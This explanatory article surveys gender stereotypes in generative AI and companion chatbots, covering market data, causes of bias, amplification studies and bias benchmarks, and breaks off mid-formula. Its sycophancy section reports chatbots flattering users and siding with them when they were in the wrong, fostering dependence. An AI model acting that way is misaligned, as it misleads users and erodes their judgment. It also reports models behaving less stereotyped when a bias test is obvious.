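# Gender stereotypes in generative AI and in companion personas

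## What gender stereotypes and companion personas are

A gender stereotype is a generalised belief about what women or men are like or ought to be like. Generative AI models, which produce text, images or speech on request, learn such beliefs from the human writing and pictures in their training data. Some of these models now play characters in companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. The character is called a companion persona and has a name, a gender, a personality and a relationship to the user. Replika, which the American company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user one companion. Character.AI, which dates from 2022, hosts many that users have written for one another. Since the user often decides what the persona is like, a stereotyped remark in one of these conversations may come from the model, the app's designers or the user.

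### Stereotypes and the harm they do

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women or men are typically like, and prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what they should be like. For example, it is a descriptive stereotype that women are more sensitive than men, and a prescriptive one that women should be warm and cooperative. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* adds that prescriptive stereotypes also cover what women and men should not be like. People dislike arrogance in anyone but tolerate it more in men, and they tolerate weakness more in women. Departing from a descriptive stereotype surprises people, while departing from a prescriptive one is likely to meet with disapproval.

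Gender stereotypes follow the division of labour, according to *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, a review of research on bias at work. Men have held most of the powerful and breadwinning jobs, so people have come to think of them as assertive and independent. Women have done most of the caring, so people think of them as kind, sociable and tender.

Many researchers compare stereotypes of different groups on two scales: warmth, which is roughly how friendly and well-meaning a group seems, and competence, which is how capable it seems. Many groups score high on one scale and low on the other. *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups* gives the housewife and the career woman as the standard examples. People see the housewife as warm but incompetent, so they like her without respecting her, and see the career woman as competent but cold, so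 they respect her without liking her. These two types also help the general stereotype survive. *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* explains that people who meet a woman unlike the stereotype often put her in a separate category and don't change their belief about women in general.

The housewife's case shows why a study of gender stereotypes should include flattering ones. A benevolent stereotype is a favourable generalisation that still confines a group to a role. For example, "women are naturally caring" is a compliment, but it also gives people a reason to expect the mother, not the father, to stay home with a sick child. A test for insults alone would not detect this stereotype in a model that constantly praised women's tenderness.

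Stereotypes are beliefs, whereas gender bias in a model is an observable, systematic difference in output by gender when nothing relevant to the task differs by gender. A model that recommends a lower salary for Emily than for James when their CVs are identical shows gender bias, but one that mentions pregnancy only when advising women does not.

Researchers on fairness in machine learning divide the harms of bias into representational and allocational. An image generator that draws every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman does representational harm, because it repeats a narrow idea of who does what, even if nobody loses a job because of the picture. Allocational harm is the denial of an opportunity, as when a screening program ranks women lower for an engineering post. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, because people who hold a stereotype tend to make decisions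 that agree with it. Companion personas mostly raise concerns about representational harm, though a companion that talked a girl out of an engineering course would do allocational harm directly.

People had already argued over how voice assistants portrayed women. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa launched in the United States with female names and voices, and in 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a critical report called *I'd Blush If I Could*, after one of Siri's replies to abuse. *Feminised by Design* (Tyagi, 2025) repeats the criticism that assistants that responded to abuse with apology or flirtation made it seem normal for women to be endlessly accommodating. The makers usually replied that customers preferred a female voice, which may be true, but that preference may itself rest on a stereotype. In *How Can I Help You?*, an experiment on conversational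 agents, participants thought competence was more fitting for an agent in a stereotypically male situation than in a stereotypically female one, although the gap was small (mean ratings of 4.62 and 4.46), and the situation made no difference to how much warmth they thought fitting. The weakest part of the critics' argument is the claim that ordering a female voice about changes how people treat women, and Tyagi does not measure this effect. In 2021 Apple stopped giving new English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice instead.

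### How a language model comes to play a character

Siri's reply was a fixed sentence that somebody at Apple had written. A companion's replies come from a language model, which composes them afresh each time. The procedure is repetitive:

1. Software cuts the conversation so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
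3. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. The model computes a new set of probabilities for the lengthened text, and so on until the reply is complete.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on everything before it. After "The nurse picked up", a model might give "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.1 (invented figures), so it would write "her" six times as often as "his".

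Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers show the model a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a legal brief to a romance novel. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same request, and developers adjust the parameters to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely. This stage is why chatbots usually sound polite and eager to help.

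A persona normally requires no further training. The app starts the conversation with a system prompt that tells the model how to behave and whom to play. The same model can receive "You are Marcus, a gruff detective who trusts nobody" in one conversation and "You are Lily, the user's devoted girlfriend" in another. Its replies will differ because each new token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Companion companies don't have to build their own models either. Futurism, citing a *Wired* interview with Character.AI's chief executive, reports that the company has moved away from making its own models and increasingly relies on open ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. Tests of general-purpose models are therefore somewhat relevant to companions, although an app's own prompts and filters can change the results.

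Customisation is everything a user can do to shape a persona. It usually starts with a choice between taking a ready-made character and building one. For *How Deep is Your Love?*, Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis (2026) tested 11 services over a week in January 2025. Some showed many profiles at once, mostly of young women. Blush copied dating apps by showing one profile at a time for the user to swipe left or right. Other services offered menus for gender, ethnicity, body shape, personality and clothes. The menus already reflect assumptions about gender. Where an app sorted its characters into categories, it often put the men in one and divided the women among several.

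On many platforms, users can write a description of a character. Qian points out in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* that a few paragraphs telling the model how to act are enough to create a new one. Some platforms pay users who write popular characters. The writer often adds a greeting, the character's first message, which sets the scene and gives the model a sample of the character's voice. For example, "Lily looks up from the stove and smiles" suggests that Lily is domestic and friendly before the user types anything.

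The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app stores facts and summaries, such as the user's name, last week's quarrel or a request that Lily stop teasing, and puts them back into the prompt. Users can also steer the persona by correcting or rating single replies. Such control is a selling point, and some critics claim that it invites abuse, but it is less complete than the advertising suggests. In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul, most of them women, who kept having to remind him of earlier conversations and rephrase messages that the platform's filters had blocked.

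Many people who talk to a chatbot about their lives never customise it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 28 per cent of those who used chatbots for social or personal purposes had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 19 per cent had named it. Only 16 per cent had assigned it a gender. Of those who did, 55 per cent made it female and 39 per cent male.

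### Two senses of amplification

People who worry about customisation often say that it "amplifies" stereotypes, which can mean two things. Amplification against a reference means that a model's output is more stereotyped than a stated yardstick, such as the training data, labour statistics or the answers of human respondents. Persona amplification means that a model's output is more stereotyped when it has a persona than when it answers the same questions without one (the baseline).

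A model can exaggerate a real gender imbalance without a persona effect, or show a persona effect without exaggerating the imbalance. Suppose that women make up 80 per cent of a country's nurses. Model A writes a hundred stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 95 of them. The count is again 95 when a system prompt makes the model a doting girlfriend. Model A exaggerates women's share of nurses by 15 points, and the persona adds nothing. Model B makes the nurse a woman in 60 of a hundred stories without a persona and in 75 with the girlfriend prompt. The persona adds 15 points, but women's share is still below the real 80 per cent.

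How stereotyped a model looks also depends on the baseline. If human authors given the same task made the nurse a woman 97 times in 100, Model A would look slightly less stereotyped than people. And if a study records what a girlfriend persona writes without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the persona made any difference.

### The market and its users

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest count of companion products, covering 110 platforms with web-traffic data from early 2025. It classes seven as general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and 49 as built for romance or sex, by far the largest group. Its category counts add up to slightly more than its total. The romantic and sexual sites drew about 29 million visitors a month worldwide. Just over half of the companies had their headquarters in the United States, which partly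 reflects a search conducted in English.

App names give a rough idea of whom the products are for. Qian cites a market report from the same year in which 17 per cent of active companion apps had "girlfriend" in the name and 4 per cent had "boyfriend". Qian and colleagues also had demographic traffic data for 55 products. Men made up between 63 and 77 per cent of users, depending on the type of product, and people aged 18 to 24 were the largest age group. In that age group, men outnumbered women by about four to one on romantic and sexual sites.

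However, these figures describe website visitors, and the researchers had much less information on mobile apps. Character.AI, whose most popular characters come largely from anime and games, reports a different gender split. PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* reports that the company said in August 2025 that it had 20 million monthly users, roughly half of them female. The two sources could both be right if women tend to use the app and men the browser, but neither has the data to check this.

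Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Those from 2026 range from a few per cent of American adults to more than a quarter.

| Survey | Whom it asked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven social or personal uses in six months, entertainment included | 27% |
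| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | US adults aged 18 to 30 with a partner | Often chat with a romantic AI companion | 15% |

The lowest figure, from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), is based on the plainest question. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks that figure down by age, giving 7 per cent for adults under 30 and 1 per cent for those 65 and over. The 27 per cent from the Imagining the Digital Future Center includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Only 9 per cent of that group, or between 2 and 3 per cent of adult internet users, had used one for romantic chat. Most of the group talked to ChatGPT and only 8 per cent had used Character.AI, so much companionship happens outside companion apps.

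The sex gap in these surveys is much narrower than in the web traffic. In the Elon survey, 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women reported social and personal use. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that young men with partners were about five percentage points more likely than young women to engage with a romantic AI. The study comes from two institutes that promote marriage and used an online panel, which may affect the overall rate of use it found more than the difference between the sexes. On this evidence, the typical visitor to an "AI girlfriend" website is a young man, but women are a large minority of the people who use AI for company, and perhaps half of the users on some platforms.

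In China the usual product is an AI boyfriend. Leading apps put male characters on their main pages, and Lai and Cheon describe women as the majority of AI romance users there. Qian acknowledges that comprehensive user data are scarce, and part of the evidence that most users are women comes from market analysts' beliefs and from the customers product managers have in mind, typically women between 25 and 35. Caixin Global (2025) put the number of monthly users of Chinese AI social apps at 71.9 million in August 2025. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports more than 147 million users for the Chinese app Xingye and its international counterpart Talkie combined, but also that monthly downloads of Xingye had fallen by about 95 per cent from their peak.

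Explanations for the difference between the two markets are conjectural. I2SC's *AI Girlfriend or AI Boyfriend?* proposes four: educated single women outnumber educated single men in Chinese cities; censorship rules out sexualised female characters; Chinese users want a responsive partner more than an obedient one; and romance games for women had already created the genre. The second complicates the others, because if censorship blocks products that many men would buy, then users are mostly female partly because of what is on sale, and the imbalance is weaker evidence of what Chinese men and women want.

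Some of these services have since closed. New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid companies, among other things, to make replacing social interaction a goal of their service. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services in response, and that users tried to revive their lost partners by uploading old chat histories to other apps. ByteDance sent its customers to another of its products, which is for building personalised characters and stories.

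## How models learn stereotypes and how customisation could strengthen them

If an AI girlfriend cooks, giggles and never argues, the cause may be the text her model learned from, the software that picks her words, the people who rated the model's answers, or the user who described her. Researchers can alter the causes that act earlier, which concern the model, and measure what changes. The later ones, which concern the user, are harder to isolate, and several are still conjectural.

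### Skewed training text

If the nurses in a model's training text are mostly women, the model will learn to predict "she" after "the nurse". Women also appear less often than men in the text as a whole. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted gendered words in two collections of training text. The smaller collection has about 100 million words and includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children. Male words made up 2.07 per cent of it and female words 1.03 per cent. In the much larger collection, from Wikipedia and books, the figures were 1.83 and 1.30 per cent.

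Such counts don't prove that the text causes the bias. Testing that requires changing the text and retraining the model, which is affordable only with small models. Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, so that "he fixed the engine" came with "she fixed the engine". The model trained on this balanced text scored clearly lower on a combined measure of bias. Since the copies had made the text 59 per cent longer, the researchers also trained a model on text with the same number of random repeats. Its bias fell only a little, so most of the improvement came from the balance.

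*Rewriting History* (2025) made a narrower change, swapping pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped occupations. The resulting models had a smaller accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it, for both men's and women's jobs. *Pythia* (2023) had reported the same effect in an older family of models, without greatly reducing their understanding of text.

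However, models do not exactly copy the gender patterns in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines speech translation systems. Their training data favoured masculine forms, and their translations generally did too, but the systems did not give each word the gender it most often had in the data. They seem to have learned a general preference for masculine forms more than the usual gender of each word. A count of how often "nurse" occurs with "she" in the training data is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will write.

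### Sampling that favours the likeliest word

When the software picks each word, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. With two candidates, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the chance of picking the first at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Suppose a model has learned to continue a sentence with "she" 70 per cent of the time and "he" 30 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, which is plain sampling, the software writes them in those proportions. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities are squared to 0.49 and 0.09, so the share of "she" rises to 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84 per cent. If the software always picks the most likely word, as it does when the temperature approaches zero, the share is 100 per cent.

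A low temperature can thus make a stereotype stronger than it is in the training text, even when the model has learned the text's proportions perfectly. It would enlarge any other majority too. If developers had tuned a model so that 55 per cent of the surgeons it described were women, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the figure to 60 per cent.

Tests on real models only partly support this. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately high bias ratios in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when the software always chose the most likely word. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that the pronouns chosen by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B followed cultural stereotypes less closely at higher temperatures if the prompt had not already mentioned a gender. *SPAGBias* (2026), which examines the places models associate with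 women and men, found that temperature made little difference to most models, but that in one DeepSeek model a temperature near zero turned tiny differences between "man" and "woman" into large ones.

Other results point the opposite way. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found less bias on several measures when the software searched for the most probable text than when it sampled at random. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, models' average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. This may be because tuned models usually disagree with biased statements, and a higher temperature makes the less likely answer, agreement, more common. Whether a low temperature reduces or increases bias depends on which answer the model is already more likely to give.

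### Amplification in image models

The classic measurement of amplification comes from photo-labelling software that predates today's image generators. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared women's share in the training pictures with their share in the system's labels for new ones. Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the labels.

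Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points in a second dataset, where the system labelled objects near a person. Amplification was greater, at 7.2 points on average, for activities in which at least 70 per cent of the training pictures showed one gender. Yet fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. A likely explanation is that a system that cannot tell whether a cook is a man or a woman will be right most often if it always guesses a woman, much as sampling at temperature zero always picks the most probable word.

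In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested whether an image generator also amplifies the gender imbalance in its training data. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw people in 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" and making 500 images for each occupation and prompt. They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupations. The generated pictures were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split of women and men, which looks like serious amplification.

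The comparison was unfair, however, because people write captions differently from prompts. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the training pictures of female mechanics, 68 per cent had captions that gave the gender, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. A model can learn from such captions that "mechanic" on its own usually means a man. When a prompt just asks for a mechanic, the model draws a man. It seems to exaggerate the bias in its training data, but it is reproducing what captions that left out gender usually described.

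Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Prompts identical to the captions | 0.68 |

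The last figure is too favourable to the model, because many of the captions stated a gender that the model only had to reproduce. Without those captions, the figure was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained in the fairer comparisons, and its size depended on the prompt's wording. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues' argument changes the explanation for the amplification more than it changes what users see. Somebody who types "a mechanic" still gets a man more often than the training pictures would suggest. The same thing could happen to anyone who gives a companion an occupation and leaves the rest to the model.

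### Raters who prefer typical answers

The people whose judgments guide preference tuning seem to prefer the more familiar of two answers even when it is no better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and looks for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score, and uses untuned models to compute how probable each answer was. The more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

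*Verbalized Sampling* goes on to derive what this preference does to a tuned model. It treats a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability. An α of zero would mean that raters had no taste for the typical, and the two estimates were 0.57 and 0.65. Tuning pushes the model towards answers that score well, while a penalty of strength β stops it from straying too far from the untuned model. Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to the untuned model's probabilities raised to the power

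γ = 1 + α/β

This is the temperature formula with γ in place of 1/T. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2, and tuning would raise the chance of a female nurse in a story from 70 to 84 per cent. If an app then sampled at temperature 0.5, the exponents would multiply to 4 and the chance would reach 97 per cent. These numbers only illustrate how two mild preferences for typical text could compound, because the calculation assumes that raters find stories with female and male nurses equally good, and HelpSteer is not a test of gender.

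Some companies use models instead of people as raters, but this may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models, too, give higher ratings to text they can easily predict.

Tuned models write less varied text, but raters are only one of the reasons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. One version first learned to imitate example answers from just two other models and lost 62 per cent of its original variety of meaning, then lost only another 4 per cent in preference tuning. A version that learned from a broader set of examples lost 38 per cent while imitating and 23 per cent in preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that found the opposite, with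 imitation preserving variety and preference tuning destroying it. The choice of examples may explain the disagreement.

Tuning made the Olmo model's fiction much less varied. In 16 attempts at the same story, the untuned model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, and the tuned versions about 2.6. However, a model acting as judge preferred the tuned versions' stories more than 97 per cent of the time, so developers who want better stories have a reason to accept less variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that characters' names, among other features, recur far more often in models' writing than in people's. Since companion personas are fictional characters, it is reasonable to expect them to have stock personalities as well as stock names. Repetition is not always stereotyping, though, since a model could keep writing about a character who defies stereotypes,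 such as a female astronaut.

### Tuning that hides open sexism

Developers also tune models to refuse insulting or discriminatory requests. This removes much open sexism, but the associations learned in pretraining can remain. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including gender. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells security tools for AI.

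Their most relevant finding for companions is that models refuse flattering stereotypes less often than unflattering ones. In fill-in-the-blank questions about race, the models refused 13.6 per cent of unfavourable prompts but only 3.4 per cent of favourable ones. The figures for caste were 8.7 and 1.0 per cent. When the models answered, they nearly always made the stereotyped choice. The gap was narrower for gender. Even so, a model with this tendency would be more likely to object to "women are hysterical" than to "women are naturally caring", and the second is the sort of belief a devoted girlfriend persona would express.

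Kumar and colleagues also claim that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it is not. Their numbers support this less well. In a very obvious test, where models had to choose which group should receive authority or resources, they refused 16.1 per cent of prompts and gave the stereotyped answer in 98 per cent of the rest. In the less obvious task of completing a sentence, they refused 9.7 per cent and gave stereotyped answers in about 82 per cent of the rest. Models resisted stereotypes in the obvious test mainly by refusing to answer. There were exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the stereotyped scenario only 16 per cent of the time when asked which of two was more plausible.

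Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, suggest one reason why the associations survive. When a prompt was ambiguous about race, tuned models, unlike untuned ones, did not represent race in their early internal processing. Their safety training was therefore not triggered, and they made more stereotyped word associations than the untuned models. Whether tuning does the same with gender is an open question. If it does, a companion could deny that women are bad at mathematics when a user asks, but still play a girlfriend who needs help to split a restaurant bill.

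### From a gendered role to a popular character

The user's part begins with choosing a role. The prompt "You are Lily, the user's devoted girlfriend" leaves out almost everything about Lily, including her job, her temper and what she does on Saturdays. The model fills the gaps with whatever is probable for a devoted girlfriend, much as Stable Diffusion had to fill in the details of a mechanic. On this account, a gendered role produces a stock character even if the user never asked for one.

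The nearest direct evidence concerns single words. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) gave nine models, comprising versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral together with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Feminine objects and settings raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent. Averaged over feminine and masculine examples, being near the object or place had 73 per cent of the effect of using it, for instance by shopping in the store. The models were evidently not reasoning about who buys cosmetics, because walking past a shop is no evidence of a person's gender.

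If this also happens in a companion's prompt, then mentioning a stove in Lily's greeting could make her more domestic in conversations that have nothing to do with food. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues used short, simple prompts, whereas a persona's prompt may run to several paragraphs. They also looked at how objects influence gender, whereas a persona starts with a gender that influences everything else.

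A written description narrows the possibilities further, in whichever direction the user chooses. Describing Lily as "shy, loves baking, adores me" moves her closer to the stereotypical girlfriend, while "a marine engineer who hates cooking and swears at the football" moves her away. The model's defaults still apply to anything the user leaves out, such as how the engineer behaves in an argument.

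Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and the main evidence about it concerns general chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the responses of 11 models with those of people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often on average. The Decoder describes the gaps in percentage points, which makes the difference larger than "49 per cent more often" suggests. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so between 38 and 55 points more often. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

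Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out whether users like sycophancy. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their conduct. Those who used the sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. Across the three experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They were also about 13 per cent more willing to use the sycophantic model again in the two experiments for which the researchers reported that figure. There was no neutral condition, so dislike of criticism may explain some of the preference. Still, a company that trains its model on users' ratings, or judges it by how often users return, has an incentive to make it agree with them.

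Replika, a companion app, faced the same pressure. When the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users were devastated and others left for competitors, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. A month later the company restored the feature for some users, although its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, thought the app was safer without it.

A sycophantic model would make both female and male personas agreeable, so sycophancy alone does not explain a gender difference. Agreeableness fits the stereotype that women should be accommodating but goes against the stereotype that men are assertive. Researchers need experiments that compare female and male personas, and audits of how far commercial companions comply with users, to find out whether a persona's gender also affects how agreeable it is.

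Corrections, ratings and stored memories could make a user's choices last. If a user is irritable one evening and tells Lily off for contradicting him, and the app stores the note "Lily doesn't argue", that note can shape her character for months. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), a critical essay on the industry, describes companions that build up a profile of the user and adapt to it in this way. If the company used ratings to tune the model, one user's taste would affect everyone's companions. The strength of these effects is conjecture, and Lai and Cheon's interviews with people about their AI boyfriend suggest that he probably doesn't remember things for months.

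Popularity rankings could strengthen stereotypes without changing any character. In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 new characters on a platform are conventional, and each attracts twice as many conversations as an unconventional one. Conventional characters then account for 120 of every 160 conversations, or 75 per cent. If the front page ranks characters by number of conversations, newcomers see mostly conventional ones, and some will copy them. Rankings would equally favour unconventional characters if users preferred them.

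Each link implies something that a study could check.

| Link | What it predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Changing who does what in the text changes what the model writes | Measured, in small models |
| Sampling | A lower temperature enlarges whichever majority the model already has | Certain as arithmetic, mixed in tests |
| Taste for typical answers | Tuned models write fewer kinds of women and men than untuned ones | Loss of variety measured, effect on gender inferred |
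| Suppressed sexism | Models refuse insults about women more often than compliments that confine them | Measured, more clearly for race and caste |
| Gendered role | A name and a gender are enough to change answers from the baseline | Indirect evidence |
| Written description | Personas follow the description where it is explicit and stereotypes where it is silent | Conjecture |
| Sycophancy | Female and male personas both give way to the user | Measured in general chatbots |
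| Corrections and memory | A persona drifts towards its user's taste, and clearing its memory reverses the drift | Conjecture |
| Popularity rankings | The most used characters are more conventional than the average new one | Conjecture |

### Vallor's argument and the reply to it

The best-known argument against customisation comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh. She told Context in August 2023 that users can make many personas more submissive or compliant, which she called "arguably an invitation to abuse". Unlike a real woman, who can insist on respect, an artificial girlfriend can fit the submissive stereotype completely and never resist. Vallor feared that men who got used to demeaning such a girlfriend would carry the habit into their relationships with people.

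One could argue that customisation is neutral, because a text box that accepts "obedient" also accepts "stubborn". Users can create a female mechanic who wins every argument or a gentle husband who stays at home with the children. A man in the same article, who went on a virtual holiday with a companion called Mina, took this view and described AI as "simply a tool". There is also some evidence that users don't want perfect obedience. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Replika users on Reddit in which men enjoyed "training" their companions to be ideal girlfriends but also wanted a little spontaneity and sassiness. This is only limited support for the argument, because the men wanted that sassiness from an otherwise quite conventional character who mixed exaggerated feminine innocence with sexiness.

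Users can create both kinds of character, as the reply says, but that doesn't make the two equally likely. If the model fills gaps with stereotypes, a conventional girlfriend takes one line to write, while an unconventional one takes several paragraphs and perhaps some corrections when the model returns to the stereotype. Many users will choose the easier option. An assertive character can also follow an old stereotype, such as the domineering boyfriend who decides where his girlfriend may go.

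Part of Vallor's argument applies even to the mechanic who wins every argument. The user can rewrite her whenever he stops enjoying losing, which he can't do to a wife or a colleague. Novelists have the same power over their characters, and few people think that writing a submissive one makes them bullies. But the comparison may not be reassuring, because personas answer in real time and can tell the user they love him. Users can make personas submissive, but Vallor offered no data for her worry that the habit will spread to real relationships.

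## Tests of word association and forced choice

Researchers can test what a model associates with women by giving it a fixed set of answers and counting which ones it chooses. Such tests are cheap and quick to score, and most work on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. Psychologists first developed them to test people.

### From reaction times to word vectors

Psychologists introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998 to study associations that people might not admit to in a questionnaire. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, women's names share a key with words about family, and men's names share the other key with words about careers. In another round, the names switch keys. Someone who sorts faster when women's names share a key with family words presumably associates women with family. Even people who support equality often show this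 difference in speed.

Researchers disagree about what word association tests measure. The traditional view is that they reveal unconscious attitudes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a rival theory, in which the mind keeps track of what tends to occur together, whether or not the person approves. That theory suits language models, which learn from such patterns in text.

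In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The researchers replaced response times with the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A name's score is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. If "John" averaged 0.30 for career and 0.20 for family, its score would be 0.10, and if "Amy" averaged the reverse, its score would be −0.10. The test then compares the men's names with the women's. Vectors learned from ordinary text gave results similar to people's, and *Bias in AI systems* describes the gender associations found in this way as persistent.

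### Sentence pairs, pronoun puzzles and questions

Later tests used whole sentences. WinoBias (2018) tests whether a system can identify who a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she had finished repairing the car". The context shows that "she" is the mechanic, but a system that relies on stereotypes will choose the nurse. The test measures bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

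CrowS-Pairs (2020) and StereoSet (2021) test which version of a sentence a model assigns a higher probability. *Feedback-driven rule induction and retrieval-augmented bias mitigation for large language models* includes both among the standard benchmarks. Each CrowS-Pairs item has two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped one half the time. A model that chose at random would also pass, so StereoSet adds a meaningless third option to test the model's language ability.

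Many of the items are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks, including these three, and found that it was often unclear what they measured. For example, a test might compare "Women are bad drivers" with "Men are bad dancers" (an invented pair). A model that finds the sentence about women more probable may associate women with bad driving, or its training text may just have contained more about driving than dancing. Averaging hundreds of such pairs would produce a precise-looking score with no clear meaning.

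BBQ (2022), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, lets the model decline to guess. In one item, the question is who was uncomfortable using a phone, and the options are a grandfather, a grandson and "can't be determined". The last option is correct when the story does not give enough information to tell. Other versions of the stories supply the missing fact, so a model that always chose "can't be determined" would get those questions wrong. In a run from July 2025 reported in UK Government BEIS's *BBQ*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 76.6 per cent of 3,680 questions correctly. That figure does not measure how many of the errors followed a stereotype, since a wrong answer can also go against one.

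### An association test for chatbots

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial chatbot's word vectors. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces an association test that needs only the model's written answers. The model receives two names, such as Dianne and Eric, and a shuffled list of words, and must write one of the names after each word. In the test of gender and power, half the words suggest power ("command", "confident", "dominant", "strong") and half suggest weakness ("follow", "submissive", "timid", "weak").

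Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, who later used the test on romantic personas, write the score as

bias = N(s, An) / [N(s, An) + N(s, Ap)] + N(d, Ap) / [N(d, Ap) + N(d, An)] − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the "stigma" term, which stands for the group that the stereotype disadvantages (here Dianne).
- d is the "default" term, which stands for the other group (here Eric).
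- An is the set of negative words, such as "timid".
- Ap is the set of positive words, such as "confident".
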